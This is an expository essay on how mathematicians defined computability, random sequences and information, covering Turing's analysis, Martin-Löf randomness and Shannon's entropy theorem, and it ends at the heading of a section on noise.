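Every primitive recursive definition is a finite string of symbols, so we can list them all, shorter ones first, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A person can compute d(n) by finding the nth definition, working out its value at n and adding 1. But d differs from each fₙ at n, so d is not primitive recursive. This *diagonal argument* works against any definition of "computable function" that lets us list the permitted sets of instructions mechanically, if each of them yields a value for every input. It therefore seems to show that no definition can succeed.

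The argument fails if some instructions may run forever, as "count upwards until you reach an odd number divisible by 2" does. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … be the functions computed by all the programs in some general programming language, including programs that never stop on some inputs. Again let d(n) = φₙ(n) + 1. Since we can write a program for d, d is on the list, say as φₖ. Setting n = k gives d(k) = φₖ(k) + 1 = d(k) + 1, which no number satisfies. So the program for d never stops on input k, and d has no value there.

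We can give d a value everywhere by setting d(n) = 0 whenever φₙ(n) has no value. The new function differs from every function on the list, so no program computes it. If a program could always tell whether program n stops on input n, we could use it to compute d, so no such program exists.

Alan Turing, then 23 and at Cambridge, relied on reasoning of this kind. He studied *computable numbers*, whose decimal digits a machine can write out one after another. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) pointed out that they can be listed as first, second, third and so on, although certain arguments seem to prove otherwise. He applied one of those arguments correctly and concluded that Hilbert's problem has no solution.

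### Church's proposal and Gödel's doubts

In Princeton, Alonzo Church based a different definition on the λ-calculus, a notation he had developed with his student Stephen Kleene. Every calculation in it consists of repeated substitution. It represents the number 3, for instance, as applying a function three times, and adds 2 and 3 by applying the function three times and then twice more. Church proposed that the effectively calculable functions of positive whole numbers are the λ-definable ones, those whose values can be calculated by substitution in this notation.

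Kurt Gödel, who was lecturing in Princeton in 1934, told Church that his proposal was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel's own candidate was the *general recursive* functions. A function is general recursive if one can derive each of its values, and no conflicting ones, from a finite set of equations by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. Ackermann's function qualifies. But Gödel later recalled that he was "not at all convinced" that the definition covered every possible kind of recursion.

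According to *Step by Recursive Step* (2014), Church had formulated his thesis by February or March 1934 but announced it publicly only in April 1935, when he stated it in terms of Gödel's general recursiveness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* suggests that he was probably reacting to Gödel's doubts. Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable and general recursive functions are the same, so the choice did not affect which functions counted as computable.

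Church presented the proposal as a definition of "effectively calculable". Emil Post, a logician in New York, objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Post seems right, because Church's proposal, unlike a stipulation, could be refuted by finding a function that people can calculate by fixed rules but that is not general recursive. Ackermann had already found a calculable function that is not primitive recursive.

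Gödel suggested that Church instead start with effective calculability undefined, state axioms "which would embody the generally accepted properties of this notion", and see what followed from them. Neither man produced such axioms at the time.

### Turing's analysis of a person computing

Turing, working independently of them, began with a person computing on paper. He asked which features of this activity are essential, and set aside details such as eating and sleeping.

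The person writes on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, with at most one symbol in each square. The number of different symbols is finite. Turing argued that if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. This doesn't limit which numbers a person can write, because a long number can be written as a row of symbols.

The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once, say B. Turing gave the example of two long rows of nines, which nobody can compare at a glance. One has to go through them a few digits at a time. Each new square the person looks at is within a fixed distance, say L squares, of one they were just looking at. The person can change a symbol only while looking at it.

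The person's next action depends only on the symbols in view and on what Turing called the person's state of mind, which together also determine the next state of mind. Only finitely many states of mind matter, for much the same reason as with the symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. Finally, one can break the work into steps so simple that each changes at most one symbol.

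With these restrictions, a finite table can list everything the person might do. Suppose there are 11 symbols (ten digits and the blank) and the person sees five squares at a time. Then there are 11⁵ = 161,051 possible views. If 100 states of mind matter, the table needs 16,105,100 rows, one for each combination of view and state. Each row gives the next step, and a machine can follow the table.

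A *Turing machine* is such a table together with a tape divided into squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time. At each step, the machine's internal state and the symbol in the scanned square determine what it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. To add 1 to a number, for example, a machine can start at the last digit and use one working state with three rules:

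- if the digit is 9, write 0 and move one square left;
- if it is any other digit, write the next higher digit and stop;
- if the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Starting from 299, the tape goes to 290, then 200, then 300.

Turing's machine can read one square and move one square at a time, while the person can see B squares and move L. To imitate the person, the machine makes several small moves and uses its internal states to record what it has read. It also works on a strip of paper instead of a sheet. Turing thought readers would agree that computation doesn't require two-dimensional paper. His student Robin Gandy later complained that Turing had argued this "much too briefly". Squares next to each other on a sheet may end up far apart on a strip, so one has to show that many small moves along the strip can always replace one short move on the sheet.

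The step from states of mind to states of a machine may look more doubtful, because a mind can do things that levers and wheels can't. Turing therefore gave a second version of the argument, in which the person writes a note after each step with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper then determine everything that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the states can be of any kind as long as there are finitely many of them, because the table records only what the person does in each.

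Turing's thesis is that his machines can compute everything a person can compute by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, since a person can follow a machine's instructions. The claim that the effectively calculable functions are the ones Turing machines can compute is now called the *Church-Turing thesis*.

Turing used this definition to answer Hilbert's question. He described a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its tape and imitates that machine. He showed by a diagonal argument that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print the symbol 0. He then constructed, for each machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints 0. A procedure for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also determine which machines print 0, so no such procedure exists if Turing's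 thesis is true. Church had published the same negative answer a few months earlier, using his own definition.

### Agreement between definitions

When Turing learned of Church's work, he proved that his machines compute exactly the λ-definable functions. Such proofs show how each system can simulate the basic steps of the other. Post independently developed an analysis much like Turing's, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them one at a time. Logicians have since proved that many other definitions pick out the same functions.

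Church argued that agreement between two such different definitions was a reason to believe both. The agreement does show that the class of functions doesn't depend on the choice of notation. Gödel thought this remarkable, and in 1946 he contrasted computability with provability, whose definition depends on the formal system chosen.

But agreement doesn't show that the definitions fit the intuitive concept. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what would rule out a systematic error common to all of them. Primitive recursion shows that his worry is reasonable. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie proved that the primitive recursive functions are exactly those computed by simple programs that fix the number of times each loop repeats before the loop begins. These two definitions look different, but both leave out some functions that are intuitively computable.

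Lists of successful cases have a similar weakness. Turing showed that π, e and large classes of other numbers are computable in his sense, and in the ninety years since, nobody has found an effectively calculable function that a Turing machine cannot compute. That is considerable evidence for his definition. But familiar examples would also have supported primitive recursion as a definition of computability before 1928, and Gandy noted that some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation".

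Gödel seems to have given little weight to agreement between definitions. Before he read Turing's paper, Church and Kleene had shown that Church's definition was equivalent to one Gödel himself had proposed, but this had not convinced him that either was right. Kleene reports that Gödel seems to have accepted Church's thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared. Gödel later called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". He still gave credit to others. Sieg discusses a manuscript from the 1930s in which Gödel credits the definition of mechanical procedure to Jacques Herbrand, Church and Turing together.

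The likely reason is that Turing had done something close to what Gödel had advised. He stated properties that people accept as true of anyone computing by rule, and argued from them that a machine of his kind could compute whatever such a person could. Church had also tried to argue for his thesis directly, by showing that any function whose values can be proved step by step in a logical system is recursive. But he had to assume that each step is recursive, and he gave little reason for this beyond examples. Turing's restrictions on symbols, attention and states of mind explain why a single step must be simple.

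In 1972 Gödel criticised Turing for disregarding the fact that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". A mind that keeps developing might pass through an unlimited number of distinct states. If so, Turing's table would not cover everything a mathematician can do. But Turing needed only to describe people following fixed instructions, so one can accept Gödel's objection about the mind and still accept Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure.

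### Proofs from axioms

In 2008, Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's list of restrictions into four axioms about human computation, which made Turing's argument a proof that anything satisfying the axioms computes only what a Turing machine can. Gandy had already given four axioms for a wider class of devices in 1980. A person changes one symbol at a time, but a machine may change any number at once, so Turing's analysis did not obviously apply to machines. Gandy proved that parallel machines that satisfy his axioms also compute only what a Turing machine can.

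Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, start from algorithms instead of people or devices. Three of their axioms describe an algorithm as a process that moves step by step from one state to the next, with each state determining what follows. An algorithm could satisfy these three and still have a basic operation that determines whether any given program will stop. A fourth axiom therefore permits only "undeniably computable" operations at the start, such as basic arithmetic. From all four, they prove that every numerical function such an algorithm computes is recursive, though it may be undefined for some inputs.

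Saul Kripke proposed a different argument in 2013. He treats a computation as a deduction. For example, if the instructions are to put 2 in a storage location and then add 3, it follows logically that the location holds 5. Gödel had proved in 1929 that any conclusion that follows logically from premises in first-order logic can be formally proved from them, and a Turing machine can search for formal proofs. Kripke's argument requires that every computation can be expressed as a deduction in first-order logic.

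The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a proof of this sort convinces only those who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculability correctly. That assumption is itself an unproved thesis of the same kind as the original. Philosophers also disagree about whether, before 1936, the word "computable" picked out a definite set of functions for the axioms to match.

Even so, the axioms are easier to assess than the thesis as a whole. Someone who doubts Turing's conclusion can say which restriction is wrong, as Gandy and Gödel did when they questioned the one-dimensional tape and the finite number of states. Dershowitz and Gurevich's fourth axiom still relies on the intuitive concept of computability, but applies it only to operations such as adding 1, which nobody doubts a person can carry out.

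## Random sequences, 1919 to 1973: definitions that were refuted

A fair coin has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of landing heads a hundred times in a row. Every other sequence of a hundred results is equally likely, yet most would surprise nobody. With infinitely many tosses, every sequence has probability zero, so a sequence's probability cannot explain why one looks random and another doesn't.

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote two centuries ago that people sort sequences into regular ones, whose order is easy to grasp, and irregular ones, which are far more numerous. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) quotes the passage. But Laplace did not define "regular". In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a definition of a random sequence, which he called a *collective*. He wanted collectives to be the subject matter of probability theory, as lines and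 planes are the subject matter of geometry.

### Von Mises's two conditions

Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Von Mises required two things of a collective:

- the proportion of 1s among the first n terms approaches a limit p as n grows;
- the proportion approaches the same p in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out.

A *selection rule* includes or excludes each term based only on the terms before it. For example, it can pick the terms in prime-numbered places or every term that follows a 1, but not every term that is a 1.

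The sequence 010101… meets the first condition with p = 1/2. It fails the second, because the rule "take every second term" gives 111…, where the proportion of 1s is 1. If 1 stands for heads, a gambler who bet on heads at every even-numbered toss would always win. Von Mises thought the long failure of casino gamblers to find a winning system was good evidence for the second condition. According to the survey *Randomness*, he compared this reasoning with how physicists had adopted the energy principle.

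He described the permitted rules only informally. If any function from past results to "include" or "skip" counts as a rule, then no sequence with p strictly between 0 and 1 is a collective. For example, take a sequence with p = 1/2, and let A be the set of places where it has a 1. The rule "include the terms whose place is in A" does not take the term itself as input, but it selects only 1s. The same construction works for every other p strictly between 0 and 1.

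Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each suggested a much smaller set of rules. According to Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen's *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, their proposals amounted to allowing only rules that select the term after each occurrence of a fixed pattern, such as 110. These rules are too weak to exclude predictable sequences. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another, as 1 10 11 100 101…, produces a sequence that passes all of them with p = 1/2, though anyone can work out the next term. Von Mises rejected the proposals because he did not accept that a predictable sequence could be random.

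### Wald's and Church's restrictions

In 1935 Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, proved that collectives exist for any *countable* set of selection rules, meaning a set whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. The rules that people can state in a given logical system form such a set, since each is a finite string of symbols. Wald argued that no application of probability would need more, and von Mises accepted this.

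Wald's construction is easiest to follow with a single rule, "include every term that follows a 1". We build the sequence one term at a time and sort its places into two groups, those the rule includes and those it skips. Within each group, we write 0 and 1 alternately, starting with 0. The result is

0 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 …

The included terms are 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so their proportion of 1s approaches 1/2, as it does in the whole sequence. Another rule could easily select terms whose proportion of 1s doesn't approach 1/2, but we can extend the construction to n rules by dividing the places into 2ⁿ groups, according to which of the rules include them, and alternating 0s and 1s within each group.

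Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein point out in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* that adding rules one by one may fail when the list of rules is infinite. A rule could include terms so rarely that nearly every one falls under a new combination of rules. Each new combination starts with a 0, so the terms the rule includes would be almost all 0s. They avoid this by adding a new rule to the grouping only after the earlier ones have appeared often enough without it.

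Wald's theorem left open which countable set of selection rules to use. In 1940 Alonzo Church chose the computable rules, the ones a Turing machine can apply. There are only countably many programs, so by Wald's theorem collectives in this sense exist. No such collective with p strictly between 0 and 1 is computable, because a program that could calculate the next term could also select only the 1s, which would change their frequency. Church's definition therefore excludes the predictable sequences that had troubled von Mises.

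### Ville's theorem

The French mathematician Jean Ville had already published a theorem in 1939 that counts against Church's definition and every other definition of this type. For any countable set of selection rules, there is a sequence such that

- the proportion of 1s approaches 1/2 in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that one of the rules picks out;
- at every point, the sequence so far contains at least as many 0s as 1s.

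The sequence we built for a single rule is an example, because each 1 in it follows a matching 0. Bienvenu and Shen note that Wald's construction comes very close to proving Ville's theorem, though neither Wald nor Ville seems to have mentioned this.

Fair coins do not behave this way. With probability one, heads take the lead infinitely often, and so do tails. The *law of the iterated logarithm* also says how large the swings are. For any small ε > 0, the number of 1s among the first n tosses exceeds n/2 by more than

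(1 − ε)√(½ n ln ln n)

for infinitely many n, again with probability one. At a million tosses the square root is about 1,146. In Ville's sequence the number of 1s never exceeds n/2 at all. Lieb and colleagues show that one can also keep the shortfall of 1s below a constant times ln n, far less than the swings of order √n that coin tossing produces.

When the proposals of Copeland, Reichenbach and Popper failed, researchers could add more rules. Adding rules does not get around Ville's theorem, because the theorem applies to every countable set of rules, and no collectives exist if all rules are allowed.

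Ville put a different kind of gambler in place of selection rules. As *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) explains, a selection rule only chooses when to bet, but Ville's gambler can also vary the stake and the outcome she bets on. She starts with a fixed sum and may never go into debt. If m(x) is her capital after the results x, fair odds mean that

m(x) = ½ (m(x0) + m(x1)),

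where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 or a 1. Ville called such a function a *martingale*. It wins against a sequence if the capital grows without limit.

Suppose this gambler knows that 1s will never lead. She starts with $1 and bets $1 on 0 at every toss. Her capital is always $1 plus the lead of the 0s, so she can always cover the bet. If the lead tends to infinity, so does her capital. Otherwise, the lead keeps returning to some value d and, after some toss T, never falls below it. From then on, whenever the lead equals d, the next result must be 0, so she can safely bet everything, doubling her money each time. She doesn't know d or T, but she can divide her dollar among strategies for all possible values, with 50 cents for one, 25 cents for the next and so on. If the capital from any of these strategies grows without limit, so does her total.

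Von Mises's second condition does not rule out such a gain because it restricts only proportions. A profit of √n dollars from n one-dollar bets is large, but it averages only 1/√n dollars per bet, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Not everyone accepted Ville's refutation. The probabilist William Feller wrote in a review that he could not understand Ville's reasons for the change. Ville's principle was that a random sequence should satisfy every law of probability one. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) calls this principle completely foreign to von Mises, who assigned probabilities to outcomes within a sequence and not to sets of sequences. One can also read von Mises's two conditions as stating only what the notion of probability requires of a sequence, and on that reading Ville's theorem is no objection to them. But von Mises had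 justified his second condition by the impossibility of a gambling system. Ville's gambler has such a system, so the collective fails as a definition of randomness by von Mises's own standard.

### Sequences without short descriptions

Mathematicians paid little attention to individual random sequences in the 1940s and 1950s. By the 1960s computer programs had become familiar, and they suggested a new way to make Laplace's idea exact. A very short program can print a million 0s, but for most strings of a million digits there is no program much shorter than the string. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that prints it. (It belongs to a single string, unlike entropy, which belongs to a source of messages.)

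Compressible strings are rare because there are few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten digits.

This gives no sharp boundary for finite strings, because switching programming languages can change all the lengths by up to a constant. Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had gone to Moscow to work with Kolmogorov, disliked these arbitrary constants and turned to infinite sequences. The obvious definition was that a sequence is random if, for some constant c, the complexity of its first n terms is at least n − c for every n, but Martin-Löf found that no sequence satisfies this.

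To see why, suppose a sequence begins 1011. Putting a 1 in front gives 11011, which is 27 in binary. A program can then store just the next 27 terms, plus some fixed instructions. The computer counts these terms, writes the count in binary, and removes the leading 1 to recover 1011. It can then print all 31 terms, although the program stores only 27. The same method saves more terms with longer beginnings, so the saving eventually exceeds any constant, including the length of the instructions.

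### Martin-Löf's tests

In 1966 Martin-Löf published a definition based on the laws of probability. Under it, a sequence is random if it satisfies every law that holds with probability one and that a program can check. Without the restriction to checkable laws, no sequence would be random, because for any sequence α, "the sequence is not α" is a law that holds with probability one, and α breaks it. Von Mises had the same difficulty with selection rules, and Church had solved it in the same way, by using only what a program can check.

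A *Martin-Löf test* is a program that, for each m = 1, 2, 3, …, lists possibly infinitely many finite strings. Let Uₘ be the set of all infinite sequences that begin with one of the strings listed for m. The probability of Uₘ must be at most 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₘ. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* compares these levels to significance levels in statistics. A sequence in U₁₀ has a feature that a fair coin would produce with probability at most 1/1,024. To reject 010101…, it is enough to list the sequence's first m terms at each level m. For Ville's sequence, we can list all the strings of some fixed length in which 1s never lead. A fair coin produces such a string with probability about 8% in 100 tosses and 0.8% in 10,000. Longer strings make this probability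 as small as each level requires, so Ville's sequence fails the test too.

Each test rejects a set of sequences that has probability zero, and there are only countably many tests, so a sequence of fair tosses is Martin-Löf random with probability one. Martin-Löf also proved that there is a universal test, which rejects every sequence that any other test rejects. If Uₘᵏ is the mth set of test number k, the mth set of the universal test is the union of Uₘ₊₁¹, Uₘ₊₂², Uₘ₊₃³ and so on. The probability of this union is at most 2⁻ᵐ(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2⁻ᵐ.

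### Incompressible and unbeatable sequences

The definition by complexity does work after a change to the programs. The earlier example got free information from the length of a program. To prevent this, Leonid Levin and Chaitin required programs to be *self-delimiting*, so that no program is the beginning of another and the computer can tell where each one ends. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for x. Then a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that

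K(first n terms) ≥ n − c for every n.

Claus-Peter Schnorr and Levin proved early versions of this theorem in 1973, with a slightly different measure of complexity.

Half of the proof is short. If we feed a computer coin tosses as its program, a particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ. The same tosses can't produce two different self-delimiting programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Let Uₘ contain every sequence that has some beginning x with K(x) less than the length of x minus m. The probability that a sequence of coin tosses starts with a particular such x is less than 2⁻ᵐ × 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾. Adding over all such x gives at most 2⁻ᵐ, so these sets form a Martin-Löf test. A sequence that breaks the inequality for every c fails this test. The other half of the proof uses the rarity of the strings in a test to give them short programs.

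Schnorr also connected Martin-Löf's definition with gambling by proving that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no *lower semicomputable* martingale wins against it. A martingale is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising lower estimates of the gambler's capital m(x) that approach the true value. The program need not compute how close each estimate is.

A Martin-Löf random sequence has no rare feature that a program can test for, no beginning that a program can compress by more than a fixed amount, and no pattern that such a gambler can exploit. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) reports that Martin-Löf thought his definition, extended to biased coins, overcame the defect in von Mises's collectives.

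### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr thought Martin-Löf's definition was too strict. A gambler who has only lower estimates of her capital may never know how much to stake, so nobody could follow such a strategy. He wanted to reject a sequence only if some effective process would make its failure evident, and he complained that many of Martin-Löf's tests had no "physical meaning". He called Martin-Löf's sequences "hyperrandom" and kept "random" for a larger class.

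Schnorr's definition requires that a program can calculate the probability of each Uₘ to any desired accuracy. An equivalent version uses computable martingales that win fast enough for someone to notice. The table compares four definitions for a fair coin.

| Definition | A sequence is random if |
|---|---|
| Church | its proportion of 1s approaches 1/2, and no computable selection rule changes this |
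| Schnorr | no computable martingale exceeds a computable, unbounded target infinitely often |
| Computable randomness | no computable martingale wins |
| Martin-Löf | no lower semicomputable martingale wins |

Martin-Löf's definition accepts fewer sequences than computable randomness, which accepts fewer than Schnorr's. Some sequences that satisfy Schnorr's definition fail Church's, so a computable selection rule can change their frequencies. The rule must then pick terms so rarely that the gambler's profits fall short of every computable target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these sequences the strongest reason to doubt Schnorr's definition. It adds that in some Schnorr random sequences, the odd-numbered results can be computed from the even-numbered ones, and vice versa. It also objects to Schnorr's motive, because a sequence could be non-random without anyone being able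 to discover it.

These are good objections to Schnorr's definition, but they don't show that Martin-Löf's is correct, and there are reasons to want something stricter. For example, Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a self-delimiting program chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. Its binary digits form a Martin-Löf random sequence, yet a program can approximate Ω from below by running all programs and adding 2⁻ˡ whenever one of length ℓ stops. Giving the tests access to a list of which programs stop excludes Ω, but other sequences then raise the same problem at the next level, and so on without end.

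### One definition or several

The claim that Martin-Löf randomness captures the intuitive concept is called the *Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis*, by analogy with the Church-Turing thesis. The main evidence for it is that definitions based on tests, complexity and betting agree. Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, accepts that this agreement is comparable to some of the evidence for the Church-Turing thesis. But she examines three properties we would want a random sequence to have, and finds that Martin-Löf random sequences do not always have them to a greater degree than sequences that are random under rival definitions. She thinks consensus is unlikely.

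The agreement is also less impressive because Schnorr randomness has equivalent definitions by tests, complexity and betting too. These three starting points can lead to different classes of sequences, depending on how much a program must calculate, whereas different starting points for computability led to the same class of functions.

In *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, Porter (2012) argues that anyone who favours a single definition must first describe the intuitive concept precisely enough to rule out the others. He doubts this is possible and defends what he calls the "No-Thesis Thesis", that no definition both picks out a definite collection of random sequences and captures everything mathematicians have found significant about randomness.

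In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), Porter proposes to judge a definition of randomness by whether it captures a notion of typicality instead of by its fit with intuition. He draws these notions from theorems that hold "almost everywhere", meaning at all points except a set of probability zero. The typical points are those where the theorem holds. A number between 0 and 1, written in binary, is a sequence of 0s and 1s, so we can ask how random a point must be to be typical. For example, every function of bounded variation, one whose total rise and fall is finite, has a derivative almost everywhere. The points where all computable functions of this kind have derivatives are exactly the Martin-Löf random numbers. If we consider only absolutely continuous functions whose variation a program can compute, the points are exactly the Schnorr random numbers.

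The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the link between randomness and derivatives has little intuitive support, and it still gives some credence to Martin-Löf's definition. That reply depends on our being able to choose between the remaining definitions by intuition. Intuition was enough to rule out 010101… and a sequence of coin tosses in which heads never outnumber tails, and both Schnorr's and Martin-Löf's definitions reject these. But no program can generate the sequences on which the two definitions disagree, and few people have any intuitions about them, so Porter's case for several definitions is strongest here.

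## Information, 1924 to 1961: a definition derived from requirements

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single string. But an engineer has to design a telegraph line before knowing which messages people will send, and so needs a measure that covers all the messages they might send. Engineers proposed such measures in the 1920s. In 1948 Claude Shannon stated three requirements for a measure of information and proved that only one formula meets them, apart from the choice of unit.

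### Counting possible messages

In *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* (1924), Harry Nyquist looked for codes that send as much "intelligence" as possible with a given number of signal elements. He related the speed of transmission W to the number m of different current values the sender can use:

W = K log m,

where K depends on how many values the sender transmits each second. With the four values +3, +1, −1 and −3, one pulse can distinguish four cases. With only +1 and −1, that takes two pulses, and log 4 is twice log 2.

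Ralph Hartley of Bell Laboratories called information, as commonly used, "a very elastic term" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*). In *Transmission of Information* (1928), he proposed a general measure of information based on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations". He treated communication as a series of selections, each eliminating the symbols the sender could have chosen instead. In "Apples are red", for example, the last word eliminates other colours but leaves every size of apple possible.

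Hartley wanted the amount of information to be proportional to the number of selections. He also required two systems to convey the same amount if they allow the same number of possible sequences. Three selections from four symbols allow 64 sequences, and so do six selections from two symbols, so each selection from four symbols must count twice as much. In general, n selections from s symbols convey

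H = n log s = log sⁿ,

the logarithm of the number of possible sequences. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*, the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

Hartley's measure ignores how likely each symbol is. Suppose a source sends the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each letter independent of the others. Hartley's formula gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits per letter. But we can write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. These codes are self-delimiting, like Levin and Chaitin's programs, so the receiver can read 0100111 as ABAD. The average length is

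½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 binary digits.

Telegraph operators already saved time in this way by using a single dot for E, the commonest letter in English.

### Shannon's requirements

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how uncertain we are about which of n events will happen when we know only their probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The same number can measure the information we get by finding out. He required three things of such a measure H:

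- H is continuous in the probabilities;
- when all n events are equally likely, H increases with n;
- when we break a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is the weighted sum of the values of H for the parts.

Hartley's measure is not continuous. An event with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as any other, but if its probability falls to zero, the measure drops from log n to log (n − 1).

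Shannon illustrated the splitting rule with three events of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We can choose among them by first tossing a fair coin. Heads gives the first event. After tails, we choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The rule says that

H(½, ⅓, ⅙) = H(½, ½) + ½ H(⅔, ⅓).

The second choice has a weight of ½ because we make it only half the time.

This rule excludes some measures that look reasonable. One is the probability that two independent draws give different results, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This measure is continuous and increases with the number of equally likely events, but it gives 0.611 for the left side of the equation and 0.5 + ½ × 0.444 = 0.722 for the right.

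Shannon proved that the only measures that meet all three requirements have the form

H = −K (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. He called H *entropy*, because physicists already used that name for a formula of the same form in statistical mechanics. In bits, H(½, ½) is 1 and H(⅔, ⅓) is 0.918, so the right side of the equation is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459. The left side, worked out directly, is ½ × 1 + ⅓ × 1.585 + ⅙ × 2.585, which is also 1.459.

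### Why only one formula is left

The proof starts with equally likely events. Let A(n) be the value of H for n of them. Ten successive choices among three options amount to one choice among 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so the splitting rule gives A(3¹⁰) = 10 A(3). In the same way, A(2¹⁵) = 15 A(2) and A(2¹⁶) = 16 A(2). Since 59,049 lies between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and A increases with n,

15 A(2) < 10 A(3) < 16 A(2).

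So A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times A(2). Using a hundred choices instead of ten narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59. Adding more choices keeps narrowing it, so the ratio must be exactly log₂ 3, or about 1.585. The same argument works for every other number, so A(n) = K log n. Hartley's formula is therefore correct when all the events are equally likely.

For unequal probabilities, we can group equally likely events. Take six of them and divide them into groups of three, two and one. Choosing one of the six amounts to choosing a group and then a member of it, so

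log₂ 6 = H(½, ⅓, ⅙) + ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2 + ⅙ log₂ 1.

The left side is 2.585 and the last three terms on the right add up to 1.126, which again leaves 1.459 for H(½, ⅓, ⅙). This method works whenever the probabilities are fractions. Fractions can approximate any other probabilities as closely as we like, so the continuity requirement fixes H for those too.

Gödel had advised Church to define calculability from axioms. Shannon did this for information, but he called the theorem and its assumptions "in no way necessary for the present theory". He included them mainly to make his definitions plausible, and wrote that the real justification of the definitions would "reside in their implications".

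### The coding theorem

The main implication is that a source's entropy limits how fast one can send its messages. Suppose a source has an entropy of H bits per letter and a channel carries C bits per second. Shannon proved that codes can send letters at an average rate as close to C/H per second as we like, but that no code can exceed this rate. The source with letters A to D has H = 1.75. A channel that carries seven binary digits per second can therefore send four of the source's letters per second, compared with 3.5 if every letter takes two digits.

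To see where the limit comes from, take a message of 1,000 letters from this source. It will usually contain about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. Any particular message with exactly these numbers has probability

(½)⁵⁰⁰ × (¼)²⁵⁰ × (⅛)²⁵⁰ = 2⁻¹⁷⁵⁰.

Typical messages all have roughly this probability, and together they have a probability close to 1, so there are roughly 2¹⁷⁵⁰ of them. This is a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages. We can number the typical ones in binary with about 1,750 digits each. The remaining messages need longer codes, but they are so rare that they hardly affect the average length. With far fewer than 1,750 digits, there would not be enough codes for the typical messages. The error per letter from these approximations shrinks as the messages get longer.

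This argument derives the same formula by counting messages, so it can persuade someone who sees no reason to accept the splitting rule. It also shows that H measures the smallest average number of binary digits per letter that a code can achieve.

Reaching this limit may require coding several letters together. If A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, the entropy is 0.469 bits per letter, but coding each letter separately takes at least one digit per letter. If we instead write AA as 0, AB as 10, BA as 110 and BB as 111, the average is 1.29 digits per pair, or 0.645 per letter. Shannon showed that when letters are independent, coding them in blocks of N can bring the average within 1/N of the entropy. The sender must wait for a whole block before coding it.

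Shannon credited Robert Fano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with independently finding substantially the same coding method. In *The Transmission of Information*, Fano (1949) took a choice between two equally likely options as the unit of information and used it to derive the average information in a choice among options with unequal probabilities.

The coding theorem justifies entropy as a measure of what it takes to send messages, which is narrower than the everyday concept of information. Shannon said that the meaning of a message was irrelevant to the engineering problem. Letters typed at random have a higher entropy than English prose, because the structure of the language determines about half of what we write, by Shannon's estimate. A machine that prints the digits of π has an entropy of zero, because a second machine at the receiving end could calculate the same digits,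 but someone who didn't know them would still learn something from the printout. Shannon said we may choose to treat the digits as random and build a system that can send any digits. The amount of information therefore depends on which probabilities we use, and the formula doesn't specify them.

### Noise and mutual information

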